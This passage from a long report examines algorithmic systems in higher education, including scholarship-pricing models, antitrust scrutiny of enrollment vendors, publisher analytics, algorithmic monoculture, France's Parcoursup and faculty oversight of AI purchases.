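where T is tuition, a is the scholarship and p(a) is the predicted probability that the applicant enrols if offered it. Suppose tuition is $40,000 and an applicant has a 40% chance of enrolling with a $5,000 scholarship and a 45% chance with $10,000. The smaller offer brings in $14,000 on average and the larger one $13,500, so a program that maximises income offers $5,000.

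The same formula can be hard on students with few choices. Another applicant has to live at home and has applied only to this college. She has a 90% chance of enrolling with no scholarship and a 91% chance with $5,000. Offering her nothing brings in $36,000 on average, compared with $31,850 for the scholarship. She gets no scholarship because she has no other college to choose, even if her family would struggle to pay.

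Predictions for individuals are also not very accurate, partly because most students apply to several colleges and the model has no data on their other offers. The errors largely cancel out in the total, which is what the finance office needs, but a student can still get a smaller scholarship because the model overestimated how likely she was to enroll.

### One poorer student or four richer ones

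Suppose a college with tuition of $40,000 has $20,000 of aid left. It can give all of it to one poorer student, who cannot come otherwise and will pay the remaining $20,000. Or it can offer $5,000 discounts to four richer students, who will pay $35,000 each. If all four would otherwise have gone elsewhere, the discounts bring in $140,000, seven times what the poorer student would pay.

But some of the four may have been planning to come anyway. The college loses $5,000 on each of them, because they would have paid the full price.

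| Richer students who would have come without a discount | Income gained from the four discounts | Income gained from aid to the poorer student |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $140,000 | $20,000 |
| 1 | $100,000 | $20,000 |
| 2 | $60,000 | $20,000 |
| 3 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| 4 | −$20,000 | $20,000 |

The discounts therefore bring in more money unless at least three of the four students would have come anyway. The college pays the software company to help it avoid those cases, shown in the bottom two rows. If none of the four would have come without a discount, the discounts are still the better deal as long as each additional student costs the college less than $40,000 to teach and house.

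Colleges made this kind of calculation long before they had such software. A reasonable argument for it is that income from richer students can pay for poorer ones and keep a struggling college open. A college can also tell the program to protect aid for students in need. But software from Othot, one of the vendors, was set by default to minimise scholarships while maintaining enrolment.

A University of Washington study described by Brookings tested algorithmic optimisation of financial aid at a large public university. The yield among out-of-state applicants rose from 12.1% under a consulting company's existing approach to 14.8% under the new plan, which gave out less aid and created a scholarship tier worth only 4–8% of tuition. A simulation for Southern Illinois University Carbondale also suggested smaller scholarships, although the university never used it.

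Vendors' own case studies also suggest that the software reduces aid. EAB credits its work with raising one client's net tuition by 33%, while the average discount fell from about 22% to 16%. Vendors have a reason to publicise their successes, so these results are probably better than typical. Brookings concludes that the software generally reduces aid, but acknowledges that the data needed to confirm this are not public. Some students may also have moved from colleges that offered them even less aid.

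Smaller scholarships can affect whether students finish their degrees. One study that the think tank cites found that an extra $1,000 of merit aid raised the odds of graduating by about 0.9%, and that need-based aid had larger effects. An extra $1,000 in unsubsidised loans lowered poorer students' likelihood of graduating by more than 5%. A college that optimises only for yield counts each enrolment as a success, even if the student leaves two years later in debt.

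### How revenue enters academic judgement

Revenue can affect academic evaluation through merit scholarships, even if admissions staff never see a revenue forecast when they read an essay. These scholarships look like judgements of ability but can be partly pricing decisions. Owens (2025), who chairs a House subcommittee on higher education, complained that colleges often base discounts on how likely a student is to enrol, so one student may pay tens of thousands of dollars more than a similarly qualified classmate.

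Academic judgement can still determine the ranking of applicants when a program sets their merit awards. In both the Washington and Southern Illinois studies, the program chose the size of the awards but had to give larger ones to applicants with higher application scores. However, a family that receives a small award cannot tell whether it reflects the student's work or the model's estimate of what the family will pay.

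Brookings recommends that colleges keep predictions of enrolment out of admissions decisions and need-based aid. This seems right for admissions, because an applicant's apparent interest doesn't measure her ability and may not reflect her real interest. For example, applicants with impaired vision may visit fewer pages of a college website that works badly for them, and so appear uninterested.

Commercial choices can also affect who applies. Universities buy lists of prospective students and use search filters to choose whose names to include. Jaquette and Salazar (2026) examined lists that public universities had bought. They argue that some filters act as "racialized inputs" because past exclusion has left them correlated with race. For example, a filter for scores on Advanced Placement exams leaves out students whose schools do not offer the courses. Those students may still apply, but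 they are less likely to hear from the university, and those who never apply do not benefit from a fair review of applications.

Public institutions face financial pressure too. McConvey and Guha (2024) studied the data and algorithms used at a public college in Ontario, and note that such systems have spread alongside business-style management of public services. A study of one college cannot show that financial pressure caused their spread, but it does show that their use is not limited to private American colleges.

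### The Judiciary committees' letters

On 1 October 2025, the Republican chairmen of the House and Senate Judiciary Committees and two of their subcommittees wrote to the College Board, EAB, Ruffalo Noel Levitz and the software companies Oracle and Ellucian. MLex's *US lawmakers query College Board over enrollment management software* (2025) quotes the chairmen's concern that colleges may use enrollment management software to "maximize their profits or coordinate their pricing, financial aid, and admission practices".

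Grassley, Jordan and colleagues (2025) explain the legal theory in the copy of their letter sent to EAB. American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree on prices, and competitors can break it without speaking to each other. If competing colleges knowingly give confidential data to the same company, and its program uses all of the data to recommend prices to each college, the company may be coordinating their prices. The letter compares this with lawsuits over software that landlords used to set rents.

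Suppose two colleges that compete for the same students use the same vendor. If the vendor's model is trained on both colleges' records, and the second college never offers more than $12,000, the vendor can advise the first that $13,000 will be enough when it might otherwise have offered $18,000. How vendors combine their clients' data is therefore crucial. The theory is much weaker if the vendor trains a separate model for each college on that college's own data, because neither college then learns anything about the other.

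The committees asked the companies about this, giving them until 15 October to describe their products, list the colleges that use them, and say which data train each algorithm. The House Judiciary Committee's *Republicans Demand Information From Firms That Help Set College Prices* (2025), a New York Times report that the committee reposted, says that EAB advertises using up to 200 variables to set a student's price and having data from more than 350 clients. This shows that EAB has a large pool of data, but not that one college's confidential offers influence what EAB tells another.

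The College Board, which licenses the CSS Profile, a tool for calculating need-based aid, said it was reviewing the letter. EAB and Ellucian said the same, and Oracle declined to comment. More than a year later, neither the companies' answers nor any findings by the committees appear to be public.

Georgia Nugent, a former president of two colleges that hired such consultants, told the newspaper that her colleges "didn't just blindly take what the algorithm said" and rejected suggestions that conflicted with their values. Her account is some evidence of those colleges' independence, but an antitrust case would depend on what they had agreed to and shared.

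In September 2025, a judge dismissed a lawsuit that accused the College Board and 40 private universities of conspiring over how they counted the income of parents who did not live with the student. MLex's *Universities win dismissal of student US antitrust claims* (2025) reports that nothing in the complaint suggested the universities had exchanged their internal aid guidelines or planned offers. The plaintiffs gave up the case a month later, according to Law360's *Hansen et al v. Northwestern University et al*.

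The other case concerns elite universities that developed a shared method for calculating aid. In January 2026 the court allowed it to proceed towards trial (Liebert Cassidy Whitmore's *Court Allows Claims Challenging Universities Coordinated Financial Aid Methodology to Move Forward*). The judge later certified a class of 74,000 students (Law360's *Henry et al v. Brown University et al*), but the trial is delayed while an appeal court reviews the expert evidence behind that decision (Law360's *Ill. Aid-Fixing Trial Delayed As 7th Circ. Review Proceeds*). Using the same supplier therefore seems less risky than agreeing on a formula with competitors.

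Even a successful antitrust case would leave most of the incentives in place. The Century Foundation's *Testimony* argues that much of higher education uses high prices with undisclosed discounts as a business model, and that antitrust enforcement can change only parts of it. A college with its own secret pricing model can charge each family as much as that family will pay without coordinating with competitors.

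### Publishers that also sell analytics

Some vendors of research assessment tools are also publishers. Elsevier publishes thousands of journals and owns Scopus, a citation database. It also sells universities SciVal, which compares institutions' research performance, and Pure, which they use to keep records of their staff's publications. The German group Holtzbrinck is the largest shareholder in Springer Nature, another big publisher, and owns Digital Science, which sells a rival to Scopus.

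This creates a conflict of interest, because a journal becomes more attractive to researchers who need citations that count when Scopus adds it, and Elsevier owns many of the journals that could benefit. There are some safeguards. An outside board advises on which journals to include, and anyone can check a citation by looking at the paper. The effect on a university's bargaining position may be a bigger worry. A university that subscribes to Elsevier's journals, stores its records in Pure and measures its departments with SciVal has to consider all three when it negotiates over any of them.

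Universities can leave a vendor, particularly one that supplies a database. In 2024, Sorbonne University ended its subscription to Web of Science, a commercial competitor of Scopus, and turned to OpenAlex, a free database whose records anyone can download. Citation data are easier to replace than admissions records because the papers are public. Switching would be harder for a national assessment whose rules specify one company's citation counts, and for researchers whose careers depend on those counts.

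*Strategic Choices*, by SPARC, an organisation that campaigns for open research, accepts that algorithms can be faster and more consistent than staff, and can provide services that would otherwise cost too much. It urges academic senates to debate the use of algorithms early. If a senate waits until the contract comes up for renewal, the university may no longer be able to manage easily without the product.

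### Donated models

A supplier can also give its product away. OpenAI, a sponsor of AAAI-26, donated model credits worth under $23,000 for the conference's AI reviews. Biswas and colleagues say that even reviewing all 30,000 submissions would have cost a small fraction of the conference's budget.

There is no sign that the donation influenced the reviews, and AAAI disclosed it. But OpenAI gained publicity for its model among thousands of AI researchers, and its own staff publish in the field. The trial also created some demand, since 61.5% of survey respondents expected AI reviews to be useful in future. AAAI could afford to pay for them or to use another company's model, so it depends little on OpenAI. A small conference that cut its reviewing committee because of a free service would be in a much weaker position if the donor started to charge.

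### The case for buying, and the alternatives

Vendors spread the cost of development over many clients. A college with 2,000 applications would pay under $2,000 at the price per application that UNC budgeted for PEG, whereas employing a data scientist half-time, at a full-time salary of $100,000, would cost it $50,000. A specialist company can also afford security staff that a small college cannot. In the EU, a college that buys a high-risk system will also leave most of the provider's legal duties with the vendor.

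A university that builds its own system controls the system's data, its updates and what is published about it. One selective American university that scores applicants has let researchers study the effects. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* cites earlier work there, which found that removing race from ranking models made the top-ranked group less diverse without meaningfully improving its academic merit, and made results more arbitrary for most applicants. A university would struggle to learn this about a model it could not examine.

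But in-house systems can be just as opaque, as the program at St George's was to many of its staff. They also depend on the people who wrote them, and can become hard to maintain, as the University of Texas said of GRADE.

A consortium would let several universities share the cost of building and testing a system without giving up control to a company. But shared services can also become too powerful, and two face lawsuits whose claims have not been proved. A judge has refused to dismiss one, which claims that the Law School Admission Council, through which applicants apply to American law schools, conspired with the schools to fix application fees (Law360's *Law School Admission Council Can't Escape Fee-Fixing Suit*). In the other, a doctor accuses the Association of American Medical Colleges of monopolising the platforms for residency applications (Law360's *AAMC Gouges Med Residency Applicants,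 Antitrust Suit Says*).

A platform is not automatically liable when its members are sued. A Massachusetts judge dismissed the Common App from a case over early admissions but let the claims against 32 colleges continue, according to Steptoe (2026), the law firm that represented the Common App. A consortium that shared essay-scoring software and test results, but not prices or scholarship offers, would probably face less legal risk.

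Open-weight models are a third option. Anyone can download the weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds, and run the model on their own computers. A university can therefore keep the same version for a whole admissions cycle, rerun an old case when someone appeals, and avoid sending essays to another company. The model also keeps working if its maker goes bankrupt. However, the university cannot tell from the weights why an essay got a 6, and it still needs people who can test the model and keep the system secure.

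Price is unlikely to decide the choice of system, at least for small programmes. Purdue's commercial model cost only $25 to run, and checking whether the scores were right would have cost more. A small college could pay a vendor to host an open-weight model, which it could later move to another host, and share the cost of testing with similar colleges. If it buys a closed system instead, it should negotiate the contract to include a full export of its records, advance notice of updates, the right to keep an old version until the cycle ends, and permission to test the scores and publish the results. Brookings also recommends hiring at least one data scientist who can challenge the vendor's claims, and setting aside a random sample of scholarship awards for people to decide without the software. Comparing the two sets of awards would give the college evidence about the product that is independent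 of the vendor.

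## Do universities still set their own standards?

A contract can give a university the right to test a vendor's scores, but someone still has to decide what makes a good applicant or essay. Institutional autonomy is an institution's power to decide by its own standards whom it admits, appoints, passes and publishes. Control over those standards can shift to the people who build a model, a system that many universities share, or the state.

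### The institution and its academics

A famous American statement of universities' power to set their own standards comes from South African scholars, whom Justice Felix Frankfurter quoted in a separate opinion in *Sweezy v. New Hampshire* (1957). The case began in 1954, when New Hampshire's attorney general questioned Paul Sweezy, a socialist economist, about a guest lecture at the state university. A court held Sweezy in contempt for refusing to answer, and the U.S. Supreme Court overturned that ruling. The scholars Frankfurter quoted, from Cape Town and the Witwatersrand, were resisting their government's plans to segregate universities by race. They listed "the four essential freedoms" of a university, which are to decide for itself, on academic grounds, who teaches, what they teach, how they teach it and who may study there.

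Only one other justice joined Frankfurter's opinion, but later judges have often quoted it. The scholars claimed autonomy only for decisions made "on academic grounds", which does not include picking students by their expected tuition payments.

Many European universities have signed the Magna Charta Universitatum, a 1988 declaration. It says that research and teaching must be independent of political influence and economic interests, so a vendor can threaten autonomy as much as a government can. The Magna Charta Observatory's updated version, *Magna Charta Universitatum 2020* (2020), calls intellectual and moral autonomy "the hallmark of any university". It also commits signatories to fairness in admissions, hiring and promotion, though it is not a law.

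Academics' freedom to use their own judgement is separate from their university's freedom to set its own standards. In a footnote to its 1985 *Ewing* decision, the U.S. Supreme Court said that academic freedom depends on the free exchange of ideas among teachers and students, but also, "somewhat inconsistently", on the institution making its own decisions. When the two conflict, American courts usually side with the institution.

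A university president who buys an essay scorer against the English department's wishes is exercising the university's autonomy, but is also taking some judgement away from the people who used to do the marking. Outside rules can limit a university's autonomy while keeping judgement with academics, as does the ban on AI judgements that Britain's research funders imposed in the Research Excellence Framework (REF).

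### Standards built into a model

A university can lose control of a standard without noticing. If its policy requires application readers to consider hardship, for example, the programmer who turns the policy into software has to decide whether hardship is worth two points or ten, and whether a night job counts. The programmer may make these decisions quickly and alone, although a committee would probably have debated them.

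The choice of what to predict matters even more. Ilse Brandt, the invented doctoral applicant, did badly when the model predicted first-year grades and well when it predicted completion of the doctorate. If a vendor chooses which outcome to predict and nobody at the university questions that choice, the vendor has set the admissions standard.

Training a model on past decisions can also slow a department's efforts to change its standards. A committee without a model can adopt a new standard in one meeting. Suppose instead that a department retrains its model every year on its last ten years of decisions, and then decides to value unusual research backgrounds more highly. After one admissions round, only about a tenth of the training data reflects the new standard, and after five rounds about half does. If the committee sees the model's scores while it decides, some of its new decisions will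 repeat the old standard, and the change will take longer still.

The department can speed this up by dropping old data or, if the system uses an LLM, by rewriting the instructions, although the model's training still affects how it interprets them.

### Algorithmic monoculture

In an algorithmic monoculture, many institutions rely on the same system and therefore make the same mistakes. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy the harvest across a region that grows a single crop.

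Suppose an applicant has a 50% chance of admission to each of five programmes. If the programmes decide independently, the chance that all five reject her is (1/2)⁵, or about 3%. If they all follow the same score, they make the same decision, and the chance is 50%.

Human committees are not independent either, because they can share tastes and prejudices. Suppose something in her file is equally likely to appeal to academics generally, giving her an 80% chance of acceptance at each programme, or to put them off, giving her a 20% chance. Her chance at any one programme is still 50%, but the chance that all five reject her rises to about 16%. The risk of five rejections under shared software should therefore be compared with a figure between 3% and 50%, depending on how much the committees have in common.

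In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) point out a deeper problem with the example, which is that a shared ranking does not change the number of places. If 1,000 people apply to five programmes with 100 places each, and every place is filled, 500 people miss out whether or not the programmes share a ranking. When top-ranked applicants accept offers elsewhere, the programmes move down the list. The 50% figure holds only if each programme applies a fixed threshold and leaves places empty when too few people reach it.

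This reply is convincing for admissions and hiring, but less so for decisions that do not fill a fixed number of places. No quota limits how many essays an AI detector can flag, so a student whose style triggers it on one course may get into trouble on every course that uses it. Similarly, an article that a shared model undervalues may be rejected by every journal that uses the model, at least if the journals publish everything that meets their standard.

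#### How better software can lead to worse choices

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, identify a different danger. Institutions that all use the same software to rank people can make worse choices overall, even when the software ranks people more accurately than each institution does.

Suppose two programmes have one place each, and the same three people apply to both. One applicant, Noor, is much stronger than the other two, who are equally good. The programmes choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked person still available. Each programme's committee ranks Noor first 60% of the time, second 20% and last 20%. The software does better, ranking her first 70% of the time, second 15% and last 15%. The table shows a programme's chance of getting Noor.

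| | Other programme uses its committee | Other programme uses the software |
|---|---|---|
| Uses its own committee | 44% | 40.5% |
| Uses the software | 50.5% | 42.5% |

Each programme has a better chance of admitting Noor with the software, whatever the other does, so both adopt it. But Noor then gets a place only 85% of the time (twice 42.5%), compared with 88% if both had kept their committees. When the programmes share a ranking, she misses out whenever the software puts her last, whereas with separate committees the second can correct the first one's mistake.

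Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this can happen however accurate the human evaluators are, if two conditions hold. When two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's first choice must be better, on average, than its second. Whoever chooses second must also do better, on average, when the first chooser used a less accurate ranking. A committee with two posts to fill may therefore do better to hire its first choice, then meet another day and rank the remaining candidates afresh, than to hire the top two from a single ranking.

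The problem disappears if the software is good enough. In the example, sharing the software would be better if it ranked Noor last less than 12% of the time. In a related model of a hiring market, *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a limit on how much the market can lose and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare.

#### Tests on real systems

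Several studies have tested whether different systems fail the same people. In 2022 Rishi Bommasani and colleagues found that training models on the same data consistently made their errors more alike, although building them on the same large model had mixed effects. In 2023 Connor Toups and colleagues studied commercial systems for text, images and speech, and found that the systems all failed on the same cases more often than they would if their errors were independent.

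Models from three companies often made the same errors in Corsi and colleagues' test on psychology assignments, so buying from different companies is only a partial remedy. There seems to be no comparable study of who gets shut out when universities share an admissions system.

People worry most that a shared system will exclude a whole social group. Hedden and Raghavan argue that this risk depends on the algorithms available. If every algorithm ranks some group at the bottom, using just one is sure to exclude a group, while using a mixture might give every group a chance. If none is that biased, using just one will not exclude a whole group, though a mixture could do so by chance.

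Hedden and Raghavan take more seriously the objection that monoculture wastes information. Several different rankings can correct each other, while a single one tends to favour familiar kinds of candidate over uncertain ones. For instance, if every department marks down applicants from unknown colleges, none will learn how well those applicants do. A single system that combined many rankings could avoid much of this, but they are unsure whether anyone could build one in practice.

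### Parcoursup

In France, most school-leavers apply for higher education through Parcoursup, a platform run by the state. In 2018 it replaced a platform that had used a lottery to fill some oversubscribed courses. The data protection regulator had objected that the earlier platform's software decided some cases without human involvement.

Applicants choose up to ten courses without ranking them, and a committee for each course ranks its applicants. The platform adjusts each ranking to meet quotas, such as a minimum share of students on means-tested grants, and sends out offers. When someone turns down an offer, the place goes to the next person on the list.

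The government published the code for this national stage in 2018, but not the rules by which each course ranks its applicants. Popular courses get thousands of applications, so many committees begin by calculating a score from school marks. The ministry supplies a tool for this, but the committee chooses the weights. Suppose one applicant has 16 out of 20 in maths and 11 in French, and another has 12 and 16. If maths counts for 60% and French for 40%, the first applicant leads 14.0 to 13.6. If the two subjects count equally, the second leads 14.0 to 13.5.

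UNEF, a students' union, asked the University of the Antilles for its ranking procedures. A court in Guadeloupe ordered the university to release them in February 2019, but France's highest administrative court overturned that order in June. It held that only applicants could ask, and only about the criteria and reasons behind their own results. In April 2020 the Constitutional Council upheld the law on condition that, after each admissions round, every institution publish the criteria it used and say how far it relied on algorithms. The Council added that a committee cannot base its decision on an algorithm alone.

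The law keeps this information from outsiders to protect the secrecy of committees' deliberations. That secrecy is well justified for discussions of individual applicants, but less so for a formula that applies to everybody. The published reports also come too late for that year's applicants, and can describe criteria without giving exact weights.

Parcoursup leaves French courses with some control over admissions, because the state sets the procedure and the quotas but their committees still rank the applicants. England's 2020 A-level algorithm left teachers with less control, because the regulator's grades replaced theirs.

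### The Justice Department and admissions data

The American government may soon use AI to check universities' decisions, although it does not run a national admissions platform. Harmeet Dhillon, who had recently resigned as head of the Justice Department's civil rights division, said on 16 November 2026 that the department was exploring the use of AI in its discrimination investigations. The Harvard Crimson's *Former DOJ Civil Rights Chief Says Division Exploring AI Use* (2026) reports that she did not say which tools it was considering or how it would use them. The division has traditionally relied on statisticians.

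Dhillon said she had opened more than 100 investigations into universities, and that dozens of these universities now send data every quarter. Not all have cooperated. The department sued Harvard for its admissions records, but a judge dismissed the case on 2 November because the government had not followed the required procedure.

Such software could influence how colleges choose students, even though it would not admit anyone itself. Suppose a college admits 12% of one group and 9% of another with the same grades and test scores. The gap could come from discrimination, or from differences in essays, interviews and choice of subject. Investigators cannot tell which from a model that includes only grades and scores. A college that fears an investigation therefore has a reason to rely more on grades and scores, even if it thinks essays are better evidence. Investigators could use an LLM to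 assess the essays too, but the government would then be using a model to judge their quality.

The American Association of University Professors (AAUP) has fought the administration in court. Its general counsel, Veena Dubal (2026), writing in *AAUP Legal Update*, accuses the administration of using investigations and grants to make universities "choose between money and mission". Dhillon's account partly supports this, since she said university leaders were cooperating because they "don't want to lose federal funding". The government has a legitimate interest in finding discrimination, and a careful analysis could clear a college as well as support a case against it. Publishing the method would let colleges and courts check which result it was likely to produce.

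### What faculty bodies have asked for

American academics seem to have little say over the systems their universities buy. The AAUP invited 5,000 randomly chosen members to take a survey for *Artificial Intelligence and Academic Professions* (2025), and about 500 replied. Of these, 71% said that administrators overwhelmingly led decisions about AI. Only 15% said they had to use AI, but about 81% had to use systems such as Canvas, a course platform with built-in predictive analytics. Some may therefore have been using AI without realising it.

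The people who replied were probably more worried about technology than most, and the AAUP campaigns for faculty control. But according to the AAUP, one respondent described specific choices that had badly harmed teaching and research because administrators saw each as "only a tech decision". Academe Blog's *From the Editor* (2026), from the AAUP's magazine, says that universities often leave out faculty senates and unions altogether.

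The AAUP wants each university to have an elected committee of faculty, staff and students. The committee would take part in every stage of a purchase, have money to evaluate products, and be able to get the university to end contracts for harmful or unhelpful products. That last power would be a big change, because advisory committees can usually only raise objections.

A second AAUP report, published on 2 December 2026, draws on a survey of more than 200 faculty members. It also discusses their limited input into technology spending, according to The EDU Ledger's *Faculty Turn to AI to Offset Staffing Cuts and Growing Workloads* (2026). But *Unmanageable Workloads Push Faculty Toward AI Use* (Whitford, 2026) reports that some respondents had turned to AI themselves, often reluctantly, because their universities no longer provided teaching assistants or graders. One scientist used it "for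 everything", including grading papers. A committee that reviews purchases would miss this kind of use, because a lecturer can paste an essay into a chatbot without the university buying anything.

The American Federation of Teachers (AFT, 2026) lists several contracts in which unions have negotiated rights over AI. At Heartland Community College in Illinois, a committee reviews proposed AI tools for grading and assessment, and the college must show the committee vendor contracts on request. The committee can make formal recommendations, but the clause AFT quotes does not give it a veto. A contract for library, archive and museum staff at the University of Michigan leaves the use of AI in their work to their professional judgement. Paris (2026) describes in *Meeting the Moment* how the Rutgers faculty union proposed terms on technology in late April 2026, including more transparency and freedom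 from surveillance.

No university senate or union appears to have publicly forced a change to a scoring system already in use. The closest case is the Houston teachers' settlement with their school district.

Faculty approval would not guarantee a good system. Insiders wrote the programs at both St George's and Austin. Academics can check whether a model reflects their standards, but they are less likely to notice a fault in the standards themselves. Applicants, who have the most to lose, rarely have a vote on whether these systems are approved.

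### What autonomy has protected

Universities have also used their autonomy to hide bad decisions. In the 1980s, Rosalie Tung complained of race and sex discrimination after the University of Pennsylvania denied her tenure. The university refused to give federal investigators its confidential peer-review files, partly on grounds of academic freedom. The Supreme Court unanimously ruled against it in 1990. If the university had won, Tung would have found it very hard to show how the committee had treated her compared with her male colleagues.

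The scholars Frankfurter quoted wanted autonomy so that their universities could keep admitting Black students, but a university can also use that autonomy to exclude people. The requirement to decide on academic grounds forbids this in principle, though outsiders still need a way to check what the grounds were.

Software can help people find discrimination, as it did at St George's, because someone has to write down its criteria or train it on recorded decisions. Hedden and Raghavan similarly argue in favour of monoculture that discrimination is easier to find in one shared ranking than in the combined results of many different rankings.

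*When is automated decision making legitimate?* distinguishes two kinds of arbitrary decision. One is inconsistent, so that similar people get different results. The other follows a rule that has no good reason, as when a coach always picks runners by the colour of their shoes. Software can apply a pointless rule as consistently as a good one, but the rule is on record, so someone who can see it can object.

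Transparency is a better argument for recording criteria than for buying software. A committee can publish its weights and write down its reasons even without software, and a vendor can keep its formula secret. If the exact criteria are public, though, applicants will write their essays to match them. This risk is smaller for school marks, which make up much of the ranking in France, because they are harder to tailor to one university's formula.
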